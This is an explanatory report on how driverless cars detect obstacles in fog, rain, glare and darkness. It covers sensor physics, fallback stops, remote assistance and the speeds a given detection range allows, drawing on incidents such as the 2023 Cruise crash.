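# Driverless cars in poor visibility: late detection of obstacles, and stopping when no human can help

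## How a driverless car sees, and who takes over when it cannot

A driverless car's hardware and software do all the driving, with nobody on board to take the wheel. Such cars already work as taxis in a number of cities. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had a fleet of 3,000 in February 2026 and gave over 400,000 rides a week. Fog, rain, dust, glare and darkness shorten the distance at which a car detects what is in front of it. The car can then detect an obstacle too late to stop for it, or it can stop in a live lane and stay there because its software cannot establish that the way is clear, as driverless cars did in San Francisco fog in 2023.

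A driverless car that stops at every doubtful signal will block streets, but if it ignores those signals it will eventually hit something. Engineers can make either failure rarer by accepting more of the other. Better sensing makes this trade-off less severe, as does help from a person who can see enough and answer in time.

### From sensor signal to brakes

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of incidents in which driverless cars stopped badly, describes the usual layout of the software. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects. Prediction estimates where those objects will go, planning chooses a path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. Some newer designs merge these stages into one trained network, which still has to do the same jobs. Perception includes both detection (something is there, probably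 a person) and tracking (it is the same person as a moment ago, now moving left at walking pace).

Cameras provide the richest picture of the car's surroundings. They produce colour images many times a second, which software can use to read signs and traffic lights. A single image doesn't directly measure distance, so the software has to infer it from size, perspective or a comparison of several views. Cameras also depend on light from other sources. They receive too little in darkness and too much from a low sun, and fog reduces the contrast between an object and its background.

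Lidar works by night as well as by day because it emits its own light. It sends out short laser pulses, usually infrared, and times the echoes. A pulse that returns after 400 billionths of a second has hit something about 60 metres away. Thousands of such measurements in different directions make a three-dimensional cloud of points. Fog and spray interfere with lidar because droplets scatter the pulse. Some of the light bounces straight back and looks like a nearby object, and less of it reaches the real obstacle.

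Radar does much the same with radio waves a few millimetres long, which are far larger than fog droplets and so pass through fog with little loss. It also measures speed directly, from the change in the echo's frequency. But radar picks up only coarse detail, so a stationary car, a metal sign and a bridge can produce similar returns, and a system that braked for all of them would keep braking when the road was clear.

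Sensor fusion combines the three into one estimate of the surroundings. Waymo's *A fog blog*, a company post from 2021, presents radar as the sensor that keeps working when fog limits the cameras. It also describes how fog settles on the sensors as droplets, which Waymo counters with water-repellent films, shaped airflow, puffs of air and wipers. Waymo has also trained its system to recognise fog around the car and adjust its driving. The post does not give the distance at which the car detects a person in fog, which determines whether it can stop in time.

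A crash in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023 shows how little spare time there is between the stages. The car, run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, was driverless and empty. Poor visibility did not cause the crash, but the record has timings for almost every step. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs them from a partly redacted investigation that Cruise commissioned. A woman walked across in front of the car, which sped up from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of its path in time. She cleared its lane but stopped in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

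The robotaxi's software had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan. It could not represent a collision between them, so it did not predict one, and it lost track of her during that collision. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it struck her. Braking at that instant would have been just enough to avoid hitting her. The software commanded hard braking about half a second later, after the car had travelled roughly four metres, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her at 18.6 mph.

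Fog or glare makes the first detection late or intermittent, which affects every later stage. Tracking needs several consistent detections to estimate an obstacle's speed, and prediction needs that speed. The car must then either brake on weak evidence or wait for more. Waiting can be reasonable because braking for a false alarm can also cause a crash. Koopman treats Cruise's half second as one data point in that trade-off. In clear air, a car often has time to wait because it first detected the obstacle from far away.

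### Who must act when the system cannot

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels that specify who must act when the automation fails. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives that duty to the human driver at Levels 1 and 2. These are driver assistance systems: they steer, brake or both, while the driver watches the road and steps in without waiting for a warning. From Level 3 upward, the system does all the driving while it is on and is called an automated driving system. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over on request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4, the system must handle failures without human help. Level 5 is the same, but with no limits on where or when the system can drive. Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel are Level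 4.

These limits make up the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, light and speeds for which the developer designed the system. A company can change them quickly. Waymo took its cars off freeways across the United States in November 2026 after a ban in California, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, mentions among the causes a car that tried to pass a rolling police roadblock. Weather limits are harder to keep to than limits on road type because fog can move into a car's route. SAE International accepts that conditions can change quickly during a trip and leaves the automated driving system to determine when a change is serious enough to require a response.

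Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that older safety engineering could rely on an operator to judge a vehicle's operating limits, as when a pilot declines to fly into a storm. A driverless car has to enforce its own limits, and it needs an acceptably safe response when conditions suddenly exceed them.

The fallback is whatever the system or a person does after a failure or on leaving the operational design domain. If the car cannot or should not continue, the fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car reaches this state through a minimal risk manoeuvre, which may be pulling over onto the shoulder or braking to a halt in the lane. The SAE definition allows both, and also allows the car to operate briefly outside its domain during the fallback.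 In fog the car will usually have to do so, and it must then look for a gap in traffic and a shoulder with the same impaired sensors that forced it to end the trip.

It is disputed whether a stop in a live lane counts as "minimal risk". Stanford CIS (2022), the blog of the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford, proposed splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best stop the car can manage given everything that is wrong, including faults in its own driving system. The *expected* condition is the stop that a working system would manage in the same car on the same road. If a blizzard makes the road impassable for everyone, a stop in the lane meets both conditions. If a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors and the car can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, a stop in the lane meets only the attainable condition, and the system has failed.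 According to the blog, the definition is circular unless the expected condition sets a minimum standard, because any system that can stop at all would otherwise count as Level 4.

The proposal seems right, but fog does not fit neatly into any of its examples. The weather is to blame if no driver could have found the shoulder, but the car is at fault if it could not get there and a careful human still could have, by driving slowly. Telling the two cases apart afterwards requires knowing how far a person could have seen at that spot.

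Pulling over can be as dangerous as standing still if the car misjudges its surroundings. After the Cruise car hit the woman and stopped, it sent a request to its remote centre but did not wait for the answer. About 0.05 seconds after stopping, it began to pull out of the lane because the software had classed the impact as a side collision, and it dragged her 20 feet. Koopman suggests, but cannot confirm, that the pull-over rule was a reaction to months of complaints about robotaxis blocking traffic.

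### The people outside the car

Three kinds of people can help when an automated car cannot handle a situation. An attentive driver at the wheel can brake or steer within a second or two. A remote assistant in an operations centre can answer requests from the car or suggest a path, while the automated driving system keeps driving. A field worker can travel to the car and move it manually. Removing the driver takes away the fastest of these, but the car still relies on the other two.

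SAE International gives an example of remote assistance in which a car stops for an object that looks too big to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to go on. Remote assistance works less well in fog because the assistant depends on the car's sensors and may see as little through the cameras as the car does.

Seven companies described their arrangements for human help in letters to the US senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that safety should not be affected if a truck gets no reply, because the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. The table shows the companies' answers and the one-way signal delays they reported to the senator's staff for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

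| Company | Can remote staff move the car directly? | One-way signal delay | If the answer is late or the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed | Safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | Withheld as confidential |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Moves to or keeps a safe position and stops |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | Comes to a "safe state" |
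| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Only a 2 mph nudge onto the shoulder, so far unused outside training | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Drives on to find a place to pull over |
| Zoox | No | At worst 333 ms | Can pull over without help |

Practice differs elsewhere. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide use remote operators who can actually drive the cars.

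For a car that has stopped and is waiting for advice, the time its request spends in a queue probably matters more than signal delay. In its letter to the senator, Waymo said that requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car usually resolves the question by itself first. About 70 assistants are on duty for the 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is enough as long as the cars run into difficulty at different times.

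On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and they all began sending requests at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a backlog built up and that late answers added to the congestion, although the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described videos of cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Some cars blocked one another, and Stanford CIS noted that remote help that handles each car separately is poorly suited to clearing such blockages. Fog could plausibly cause the same surge in requests, since one bank can cover a whole district within minutes.

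The link can also fail altogether. Koopman and Widen mention a group of robotaxis that got stranded in San Francisco, reportedly because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile network. Remote staff may also respond promptly but give the wrong answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation into an incident in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Every company in the table gave assurances that its cars disregard unsafe advice, but none would disclose how often its remote staff step in. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the safety of the car and its remote staff should be judged together, and outsiders can hardly do that without those figures.

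When remote help does not work, someone has to go to the car. Cruise's contractors reached the October 2023 crash between 10 and 45 minutes after it happened. In Austin in early 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting until a police officer got into the car and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The car stays where its fallback left it until someone arrives, so a stop that looked acceptable for thirty seconds may last half an hour.

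### What crashes with a driver on board can tell

Much of the crash evidence on poor visibility comes from driver assistance systems, which a human supervises. Koopman and Widen treat the presence of a safety driver as irrelevant to their list of failures, because a fault that occurred with one might also occur without one. This is sound as a claim about what can happen. If a camera-based system failed to detect a stopped truck in low sun, that combination of sensor, software and light can fail, and a driverless car built the same way has the same weakness until someone shows otherwise.

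The crash record of driver assistance systems is weak evidence of how often driverless cars would miss obstacles. Attentive drivers catch many of the system's misses before they cause crashes, so the crash count understates the misses. Inattentive drivers add crashes by leaving a system on in conditions it wasn't designed for. The hardware often differs too: many driver assistance systems have no lidar, and people use them at highway speed on roads that a robotaxi company might exclude. Koopman and Widen describe a series of at least 14 collisions with emergency vehicles, in which the common theme was a system that did not enforce its operational design domain and only weakly checked the driver's attention. The domain problem also applies to driverless cars, but the attention problem does not because they have no driver.

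Test cars with a safety driver are a closer match to driverless cars, since they may carry the same sensors and software. But when the driver intervenes, somebody has to simulate what the car would have done next. Crashes under supervision are least useful for studying stops in traffic, because when a supervised car halts in a bad place, the driver drives it away and usually no record of the stop survives.

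## Sensor range in fog, rain, glare and darkness, and the speed it allows

How far ahead a driverless car detects an obstacle in fog can be partly worked out from physics, though it cannot be determined from crashes that happened under a supervising driver. The same physics applies to driver assistance systems and automated driving systems, because droplets scatter light in the same way for both. The detection range can then be used to calculate the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time.

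### How fog weakens light

Fog droplets are roughly 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre across. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the light entering it, so after d metres the fraction exp(−σd) of a beam remains, where the extinction coefficient σ is larger in denser fog. Meteorologists usually express fog density as the meteorological optical range V, the distance over which a beam falls to 5% of its original strength. Setting exp(−σV) = 0.05 gives σ = ln(20)/V, or about 3/V.

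For a camera, the damage is a loss of contrast. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a collection of simulated drives in three densities of fog, compute the brightness of each foggy pixel as

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−σd)

where J is the light that leaves the object, A is the brightness of the fog and d is the distance. At long distances t is close to zero and every pixel approaches the same grey, A. The contrast between a dark car and the fog behind it shrinks by the factor t.

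Light from an object crosses the fog once to reach the camera, but a lidar pulse has to travel there and back, so its signal shrinks by a factor of exp(−2σd), where σ is the fog's extinction coefficient and d is the distance. If the optical range is 50 m, σ is about 0.06 per metre. For an object 40 m away, the camera then keeps exp(−2.4), or about 9%, of the contrast, while the lidar keeps exp(−4.8), or about 0.8%, of its signal. These figures assume that σ is the same for visible light and the lidar's infrared. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (Srivastav and Mandal, 2023) applies a sea-fog model to San Francisco that supports this assumption, since its σ differs by only about 1% between green light and a typical lidar wavelength.

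The two percentages exaggerate the gap between the sensors. Lidar echoes weaken with the square of the distance even in clear air, so the receiver has to handle very faint ones anyway. A more informative measure is the distance at which the same object would return an equally faint echo in clear air. For an object at 40 m in this fog, that distance is about 440 m, and the lidars that Srivastav and Mandal compare reach 200 m. Such a lidar would lose the object beyond about 31 m in this fog. Cameras have no fixed cut-off at 5% contrast either, since software can amplify a faint difference as long as it exceeds the noise in the image. A detector's range may therefore be shorter or longer than the optical range, which is a property of the air.

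Fog droplets also reflect some of the lidar's light back to the sensor, an effect called backscatter. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, split the received signal into an echo from the solid object, weakened by exp(−2σd), and a smeared echo from the fog. In the denser of their two examples, the fog's echo is stronger than that of an object 30 m away. A lidar that records only the strongest echo would then show a point where there is only fog and miss the object. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) describes these ghost points as a veil near the car that can hide real objects.

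Fog does not produce ghost points evenly around a car. In one real scene that Hahner and colleagues examined, ghost points appeared on the side where the land was open behind a guardrail and were almost absent on the side where a hill stood close to the road. The hill returned a stronger echo than the fog, while over open ground the fog's echo was the strongest. This is a problem for a car because the lane ahead is usually one of the most open directions. Many lidars can report the last echo of each pulse as well as the strongest, which removes some ghost points, but a significant number remained in their data.

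Two fogs with the same optical range can scatter different amounts of light back to the sensor. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) therefore calculates both backscatter and optical range from droplet sizes, rather than assuming a fixed relationship between them. A speed limit based only on optical range would account for signal loss better than for false detections caused by backscatter.

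Much fog is far thinner than in the example. Waymo describes an optical range of 500 m as very foggy, and Waymo's photograph at 1,300 m does not look foggy. With a range of 500 m, an object 50 m away keeps 74% of its contrast and 55% of its lidar signal, which should rarely cause problems at city speeds. Serious losses begin at around 100 m.

### What radar gains and loses with its longer waves

Automotive radar works at about 77 GHz, where the wavelength of about 4 mm is at least a hundred times the diameter of a fog droplet. Srivastav and Mandal calculated that over 200 m in fog with a visibility of 50 m, radar is almost unaffected, while lidar loses most of its signal. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) also models fog as affecting lidar far more than radar.

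Radar picks up less detail than lidar because its waves are longer. An antenna of a given size separates directions less finely as the wavelength grows, and a car has room for only a small antenna. In the comparison by Srivastav and Mandal, a newer imaging radar separates directions 1° apart and an older long-range radar 1.5°, against 0.1° for a spinning lidar. At 100 m, those angles correspond to 1.7 m, 2.6 m and 17 cm. A stopped car and a signpost beside the lane can therefore merge into one radar return. The older radars don't measure height, so they cannot distinguish a lorry in the lane from a bridge above it.

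Flat surfaces cause false radar returns. Many more surfaces in a street are smooth enough to mirror 4 mm radar waves than to mirror light, and an echo that bounces off a wall on its way back seems to come from somewhere else. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (2021) collects and labels such ghost objects, which can make a car brake unnecessarily.

Radar measures speed well, so it can separate two objects moving at different speeds even when they are too close in angle to tell apart. This helps little with stationary objects. From a car moving at speed v, every stationary object approaches at v·cos θ, where θ is the object's angle from the direction of travel. *RadarTrack* (2025) uses this relation to sort stationary objects from moving ones. A cyclist crossing the road stands out because their speed doesn't fit the relation. A car stopped in the lane does fit it, as do the kerb, the barrier and the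 sign behind it, so speed does little to distinguish the car from them.

In *RadarScenes* (2021), a set of recordings from 100 km of roads, over 90% of the radar points came from static surroundings. Engineers who want to detect moving objects often discard those points. *SAFERad* (2025) lists this among its filtering strategies, and *RaMOD* (2026) removes all returns whose speed matches that of the static surroundings, including those from parked vehicles, before its detector runs. This is sensible for a detector of moving objects when a camera or lidar detects the stationary ones. In dense fog, the camera and lidar may provide no useful data, and the filter then removes the only evidence of a stopped car.

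Ford built a similar compromise into a driver assistance system. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the adaptive cruise control in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E does not slow for stationary vehicles, meaning those its sensors have never registered as moving, when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Ford feared that the system would mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped cars and that sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. The supervising driver is supposed to brake in these cases. A driverless car has no such driver, so it needs higher-resolution radar, lidar or a lower speed.

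### Glare, darkness, rain, snow, dust and dirt

A low sun or an oncoming headlight can saturate part of a camera's image, pushing pixels to their maximum value. Software can amplify the faint contrast that fog leaves, but it cannot recover detail from saturated pixels. The fault catalogue *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) links saturation to missed targets. In *SoK* (2024), a study of camera security, researchers aimed a laser rangefinder into a camera from just below a stop sign 10 m away, and the detection software missed the sign. With high dynamic range imaging, which keeps detail in very bright and very dark areas, the software found the sign again with a score of 0.99. The software also mistook a building for a train, and high dynamic range imaging did not correct that error. A laser is a harsher and narrower light source than the sun, so the test shows how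 strong light can cause detection errors but not how often sunlight would.

Stray light inside a lidar sensor causes a form of glare that creates false points. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026) presents a software method that removes this glare, but the method has not yet been tested in outdoor traffic, where sunlight is stronger, and it relies on a calibration that dust, condensation or scratches may spoil.

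Darkness alone affects only the camera, which relies on street lamps, headlights and the obstacle's own lights. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested automatic emergency braking, a driver assistance function, on dummy pedestrians at night. Fortune's *automatic braking not effective at spotting nighttime pedestrians* (2022) reported that more than half of the 23 cars missed the dummy or slowed too late. Newer systems may well do better. Darkness and fog together are worse for a camera than the 9% in the example suggests. If only the car's own headlights light an obstacle, the light must cross the fog twice, as a lidar pulse does, and the droplets scatter some of it back into the lens. Light from another car's tail lights crosses the fog only once.

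Rain impairs sensors less than fog does because its drops are larger and much further apart. Sources disagree about which sensor loses more signal. Srivastav and Mandal calculate a small loss for both, with radar losing more than lidar. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) puts the loss in heavy rain of 25 mm an hour at about 10 decibels per kilometre for radar and 35 for lidar. The disagreement hardly matters at stopping distances. Even on the 2021 paper's figures, radar loses 1 decibel and lidar 3.5 over the round trip to an object 50 m away. The equation in *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) shows that radar echoes fade with the fourth power of distance in any weather, so losing 1 decibel makes the object look as faint as it would at 53 m in dry air. For lidar the equivalent is 75 m. By comparison,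 the fog in the earlier example made an object at 40 m look as faint as one at 440 m.

False echoes from raindrops are the bigger problem for radar. In measurements reported in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), a radar detected raindrops out to about 5 m in light rain and 11 m in heavy rain. Spray from other vehicles can also cause false detections, according to *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021), and a film of water on the sensor can bend the radar beam. Rain also lengthens the braking distance, regardless of the sensors used.

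Snowflakes show up as points in lidar data, and a passing vehicle can lift enough snow to look solid. *All Weather Perception* (2016) reports that snow trailing behind a vehicle caused the software to track objects that did not exist. The snow's echoes were as strong as those of real objects, so filtering by strength could not separate them. Exhaust plumes also produced lidar returns. The study's radar was unaffected by the spray, which is better than the warning about false detections would suggest and may depend on the sensor and the amount of water. According to the 2021 survey, radar loses about 6 decibels per kilometre in heavy snowfall, less than in heavy rain.

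Dust affects cameras and lidar much as fog does, but it comes in clouds with sharp edges. *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021) found that clouds of flour, cement and calcium carbonate all returned lidar light, most strongly from the side facing the sensor, and weakened the echoes of a car and a truck. *Autoware in Construction* (2026), on driverless vehicles for building sites, reports that the strongest echoes came mostly from a nearby dust cloud, while the last echoes preserved more of the ground and other surfaces beyond it. The dust echoes were weak, and the cones and a mannequin behind the cloud stayed bright, so a simple brightness threshold could remove the dust. I would not extend this result to every obstacle, because a dark object behind dust may return as little light as the dust does, and the threshold would then remove it too.

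Dirt on the lens blocks part of a camera's view rather than shortening its range. If mud covers the part of the image where a crossing pedestrian would appear, driving more slowly does not uncover it. Soiling harms cameras much more than other sensors, according to *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022). In its example, the software still detected a bus behind a water drop on the lens but missed much of the road surface there. *SoilingNet* (2019) locates dirt within the image so that the car can clean the lens or rely less on only the affected part. The cleaning system it describes sprays warm water from a tank that somebody has to refill.

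### The speed that a detection range allows

Suppose a car travelling at speed v detects a stationary obstacle at distance d. During the reaction time τ it covers vτ without slowing. It then brakes with constant deceleration a and needs another v²/(2a) to stop. To stop just short of the obstacle, it must satisfy

vτ + v²/(2a) = d

Multiplying by 2a gives v² + 2aτv − 2ad = 0, whose positive solution is

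v = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2ad)

With a detection range of 50 m, a reaction time of 0.5 s and firm braking at 6 m/s², the highest safe speed is 21.7 m/s, or 78 km/h. If the car drives at that speed but detects the obstacle only at 30 m, it travels 10.8 m before the brakes act. Over the remaining 19.2 m it slows only to about 56 km/h, which is its speed when it reaches the obstacle.

Losing 20 m of warning has turned a stop into a collision at more than two thirds of the original speed, because each metre of braking takes the same amount off the square of the speed. The speed therefore drops slowly at first and quickly at the end. In an NTSB example for driver assistance systems under a new US braking standard, a car at 62 mph that brakes as hard as a dry road normally allows needs 146 feet to stop. A car at 74 mph that starts braking 146 feet from an obstacle hits it at about 39 mph. Late braking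 still greatly reduces the risk of injury to people in the cars. The NTSB cites a study that put the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. Late braking would protect a pedestrian far less.

On packed snow, a car may decelerate at only about 2 m/s². The same 50 m of detection range then allows a speed of 47 km/h. A car travelling at 78 km/h would hit the obstacle at about 64 km/h, even though its sensors worked as well as on the dry road.

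The fog and stopping equations together give a rough maximum speed for each fog density. The table assumes a lidar that detects a given object at 200 m in clear air, the same 0.5 s reaction time, and no backscatter.

| Optical range | Contrast left at 40 m | Lidar signal left at 40 m | Lidar detection range | Highest speed, dry road | Highest speed, packed snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 67% | 45% | 85 m | 105 km/h | 63 km/h |
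| 165 m | 48% | 23% | 63 m | 89 km/h | 54 km/h |
| 100 m | 30% | 9% | 48 m | 76 km/h | 46 km/h |
| 50 m | 9% | 0.8% | 31 m | 60 km/h | 37 km/h |

These speeds are upper limits. A detector usually needs several points on an object before it reports the object, ghost points interfere with detection, and a dark coat reflects less than a white van. The real detection range is therefore shorter, and only measurements can determine by how much.

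### Where the stopping rule falls short

The rule assumes that the obstacle stands still. If two cars approach each other on a single-track road and detect each other at 50 m, each has only 25 m in which to stop, which reduces the highest speed from 78 to 52 km/h. A pedestrian may be outside the lane when the car detects them and then walk into it, so the car must predict that movement or allow for it.

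For traffic moving in the same direction, the required gap is smaller. The best-known formal rule is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the driver assistance supplier Mobileye published in 2017. Its minimum distance to a vehicle in front is

d = vτ + ½pτ² + (v + pτ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where v is the speed of the car behind and u that of the car in front. The rule assumes that the car behind may accelerate at up to p during its reaction time and then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes no harder than B. If both travel at 78 km/h, with τ = 0.5 s, p = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 25 m. If the vehicle in front is stationary, it must be 54 m. That is slightly more than the 50 m of the simpler rule because the car might have been accelerating when the obstacle came into range.

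The smaller gap is safe only if the car in front slows by braking. That car may instead hit something and stop almost at once, or swerve and reveal a stationary vehicle. The NTSB found that in both of the Ford crashes another car had swerved around the stopped vehicle moments earlier. The formula also assumes that everyone's position and speed are known, but fog makes these uncertain. Where the view is blocked, Mobileye's rules do require the car to allow for a road user emerging at a reasonable speed. On a street lined with parked vans, the blocked view can matter more than the weather. Even on a clear day, someone who steps out 10 m ahead is safe only if the car is doing 30 km/h or less.

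In patchy fog, a car may have to slow before it reaches a thicker bank. On the table's figures, a car going from fog with an optical range of 300 m into a bank with a range of 50 m must slow from 105 to 60 km/h. At a comfortable 2 m/s², this takes about 140 m. Unless the car is warned of the bank that far ahead, it enters too fast and stays too fast until it has slowed to 60 km/h. It could brake harder, but a human driver following at 105 km/h might not brake as hard. The stopping rule accounts only for obstacles ahead, so the speed it gives can make a collision from behind more likely.

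Finally, the car has to estimate its detection range d, and the estimate can be wrong. The range depends on the object as well as on the air, so the relevant value is the range for the hardest object to detect that the car must stop for, perhaps a person in dark clothes or a tyre on the road. When a sensor receives no echo, the lane may be empty, or fog may have made the echo too weak to detect.

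### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla is the best-known advocate of driving with cameras alone and began removing radar from its new cars in 2021. One argument for this design is that people drive by sight, and road signs, markings and signals are made for human eyes. Cameras are also cheap, so a company can put them on every car it sells and collect a lot of driving data to train its software. Srivastav and Mandal note that spinning lidars are expensive and need a lot of maintenance, so mostly ride services use them, although newer lidars without spinning parts cost less.

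Training on foggy images can recover some of the accuracy that a camera-based detector loses in fog. Panwar and colleagues scored a camera-based vehicle detector from 0 to 1, penalising missed vehicles and false alarms. After training on clear images only, it scored 0.69 in clear air and 0.27 in simulated fog with an optical range of 50 m. After training on foggy images, it scored 0.65 in the same fog. The result is encouraging for cameras, but all the fog was simulated with one equation, and the images contain no pedestrians or cyclists.

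Human drivers crash in fog, but they show that driving on vision alone is possible if the driver slows down enough. A camera-only car could in principle slow down in the same way, and it would be as safe as a car with more sensors if it always kept to the speed its detection range allowed. Its trips would be slower, and it would have to stop more often. A car whose other sensors extend the range can keep going, which is a large part of the commercial case for them. Waymo makes the same point in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) about its heated, self-cleaning sensors, which it says save its cars from having to pull over. Like Waymo's earlier post on fog, this one gives no detection ranges.

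Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has claimed that extra sensors reduce safety because the software may rely on the wrong one when radar or lidar disagrees with the cameras. The claim has some merit. False radar detections and radar reflections from bridges do cause needless braking, and software that detects objects separately with each sensor before combining the results may weight them badly. Srivastav and Mandal describe how such software can keep giving little weight to radar's information about an object's shape in bad weather, even when that information has become more reliable than lidar's.

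In one of the Ford crashes, which was fatal, the sensors disagreed. The supervised car was travelling at 72 mph at night. According to NTSB, its camera detected no threat, and the combined system detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, most likely through radar alone. The system's confidence was too low to trigger emergency braking. Removing the radar would not have helped, since the camera had missed the stopped car. At that speed the car covers about 13 m in 0.4 seconds, so even immediate braking would have done little more than reduce the force of the impact.

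A better reply to Musk is that disagreement between sensors is useful information. If the radar detects something at 40 m and the camera shows only grey, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down while it checks. A camera-only car has no second reading to alert it. Slowing at every disagreement would bring back the false alarms, so the benefit depends on software that learns which sensor to rely on in which weather. Srivastav and Mandal favour networks that combine the sensors' data before identifying objects, because such networks could learn this.

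In tests so far, adding radar has improved detection in fog only modestly. When Panwar and colleagues added radar to a detector that already used cameras and lidar, its score rose from 0.768 to 0.778 in light fog, from 0.761 to 0.773 in moderate fog and from 0.655 to 0.663 in dense fog. The gain was smallest in dense fog, even though the other sensors are weakest there. The simulation favoured radar by leaving its signal unaffected by fog, but the radar faced forward and covered only 43% of the vehicles to be found, which limited how much it could help.

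Using several sensor types helps most at night and against a low sun, when lidar still works at nearly full range and detects a detailed outline of a person the camera may miss. It helps less in dense fog, where the camera and lidar both fail because fog scatters the light they rely on. The car then depends on radar, whose hardest task is telling a stopped vehicle from the roadside.

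## Choosing an action when none is clearly safe

Suppose a driverless car in fog picks up a weak radar return 60 metres ahead while its camera shows only grey. The return may come from a stopped car or from a sign on the verge. The software can wait for more readings, but at 78 km/h the car covers almost 22 metres each second. If the car stops to wait, another vehicle may run into it. Waiting has risks too, so the software has to weigh it against the other actions.

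With nobody at the wheel, the automated driving system has roughly five options.

| Action | What happens to the risk ahead | What risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at the same speed | It stays as it was | None |
| Slow down | The stopping distance shrinks, and the sensors get more readings per metre | Faster traffic may hit the car from behind |
| Creep forward | At 10 km/h, the car can stop within about 2 m | On a fast road, almost as much as a full stop |
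| Stop in the lane | The car no longer drives into anything | A rear-end collision or a blocked road, for as long as the stop lasts |
| Pull over | It ends once the car is off the road | The car may hit something while crossing space it can barely see |

When a building hides the traffic at a junction, human drivers pull slightly ahead for a better view and turn only after confirming a gap, as *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment* (2018) describes. Researchers at MIT and Toyota built similar behaviour into a model that may recommend stopping, going or nudging forward to gather more data, according to Tech Briefs' *System Helps Autonomous Cars Move Safely*. Once the risk is at its lowest, the car drives through the junction without stopping, because lingering there makes a collision more likely. VentureBeat's *MIT CSAIL teaches autonomous cars to navigate occluded intersections safely* reports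 that the team ran the model on remote-control cars.

Creeping forward reveals less in fog than at a blind corner. At a corner, half a metre can reveal a whole street once the line of sight clears the building, but in fog the car sees only one metre further for each metre it moves. Creeping in fog helps most when the sensors have already picked up a possible obstacle. If the optical range is 50 m, moving from 40 m to 30 m from an object makes its lidar echo about six times stronger.

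### When stopping costs less than going on

Whether the car should stop depends on the road, as a short calculation shows. Let the harm from hitting an obstacle be 1, and let p be the probability that there is one in the lane. The expected harm from going on is then p. Let S be the expected harm from stopping, which here is the probability that someone hits the car from behind, multiplied by the harm of that collision relative to hitting the obstacle. The car should stop when p is greater than S.

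On a quiet street, where the few drivers who come along have time to brake, S might be 0.001. On a foggy motorway it might be 0.02. Both numbers are invented for illustration. If the same radar return gives p = 0.01 in both places, the car should stop on the street, where the expected harm from stopping is a tenth of that from going on. On the motorway it should keep going, because stopping would double the expected harm.

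Driving on is still a terrible option if it carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of hitting a stopped car at motorway speed. Over a hundred such returns, it would lead to one collision on average. It comes out ahead in the calculation only because the one alternative considered so far is worse, which is a good reason to look for a third option.

Suppose slowing down for a closer look adds a loss c and always shows whether the obstacle is real. The car then stops only if the obstacle is real, so the expected loss is c + pS. On the motorway this is c + 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for driving on, so the look is worth taking if c is below 0.0098.

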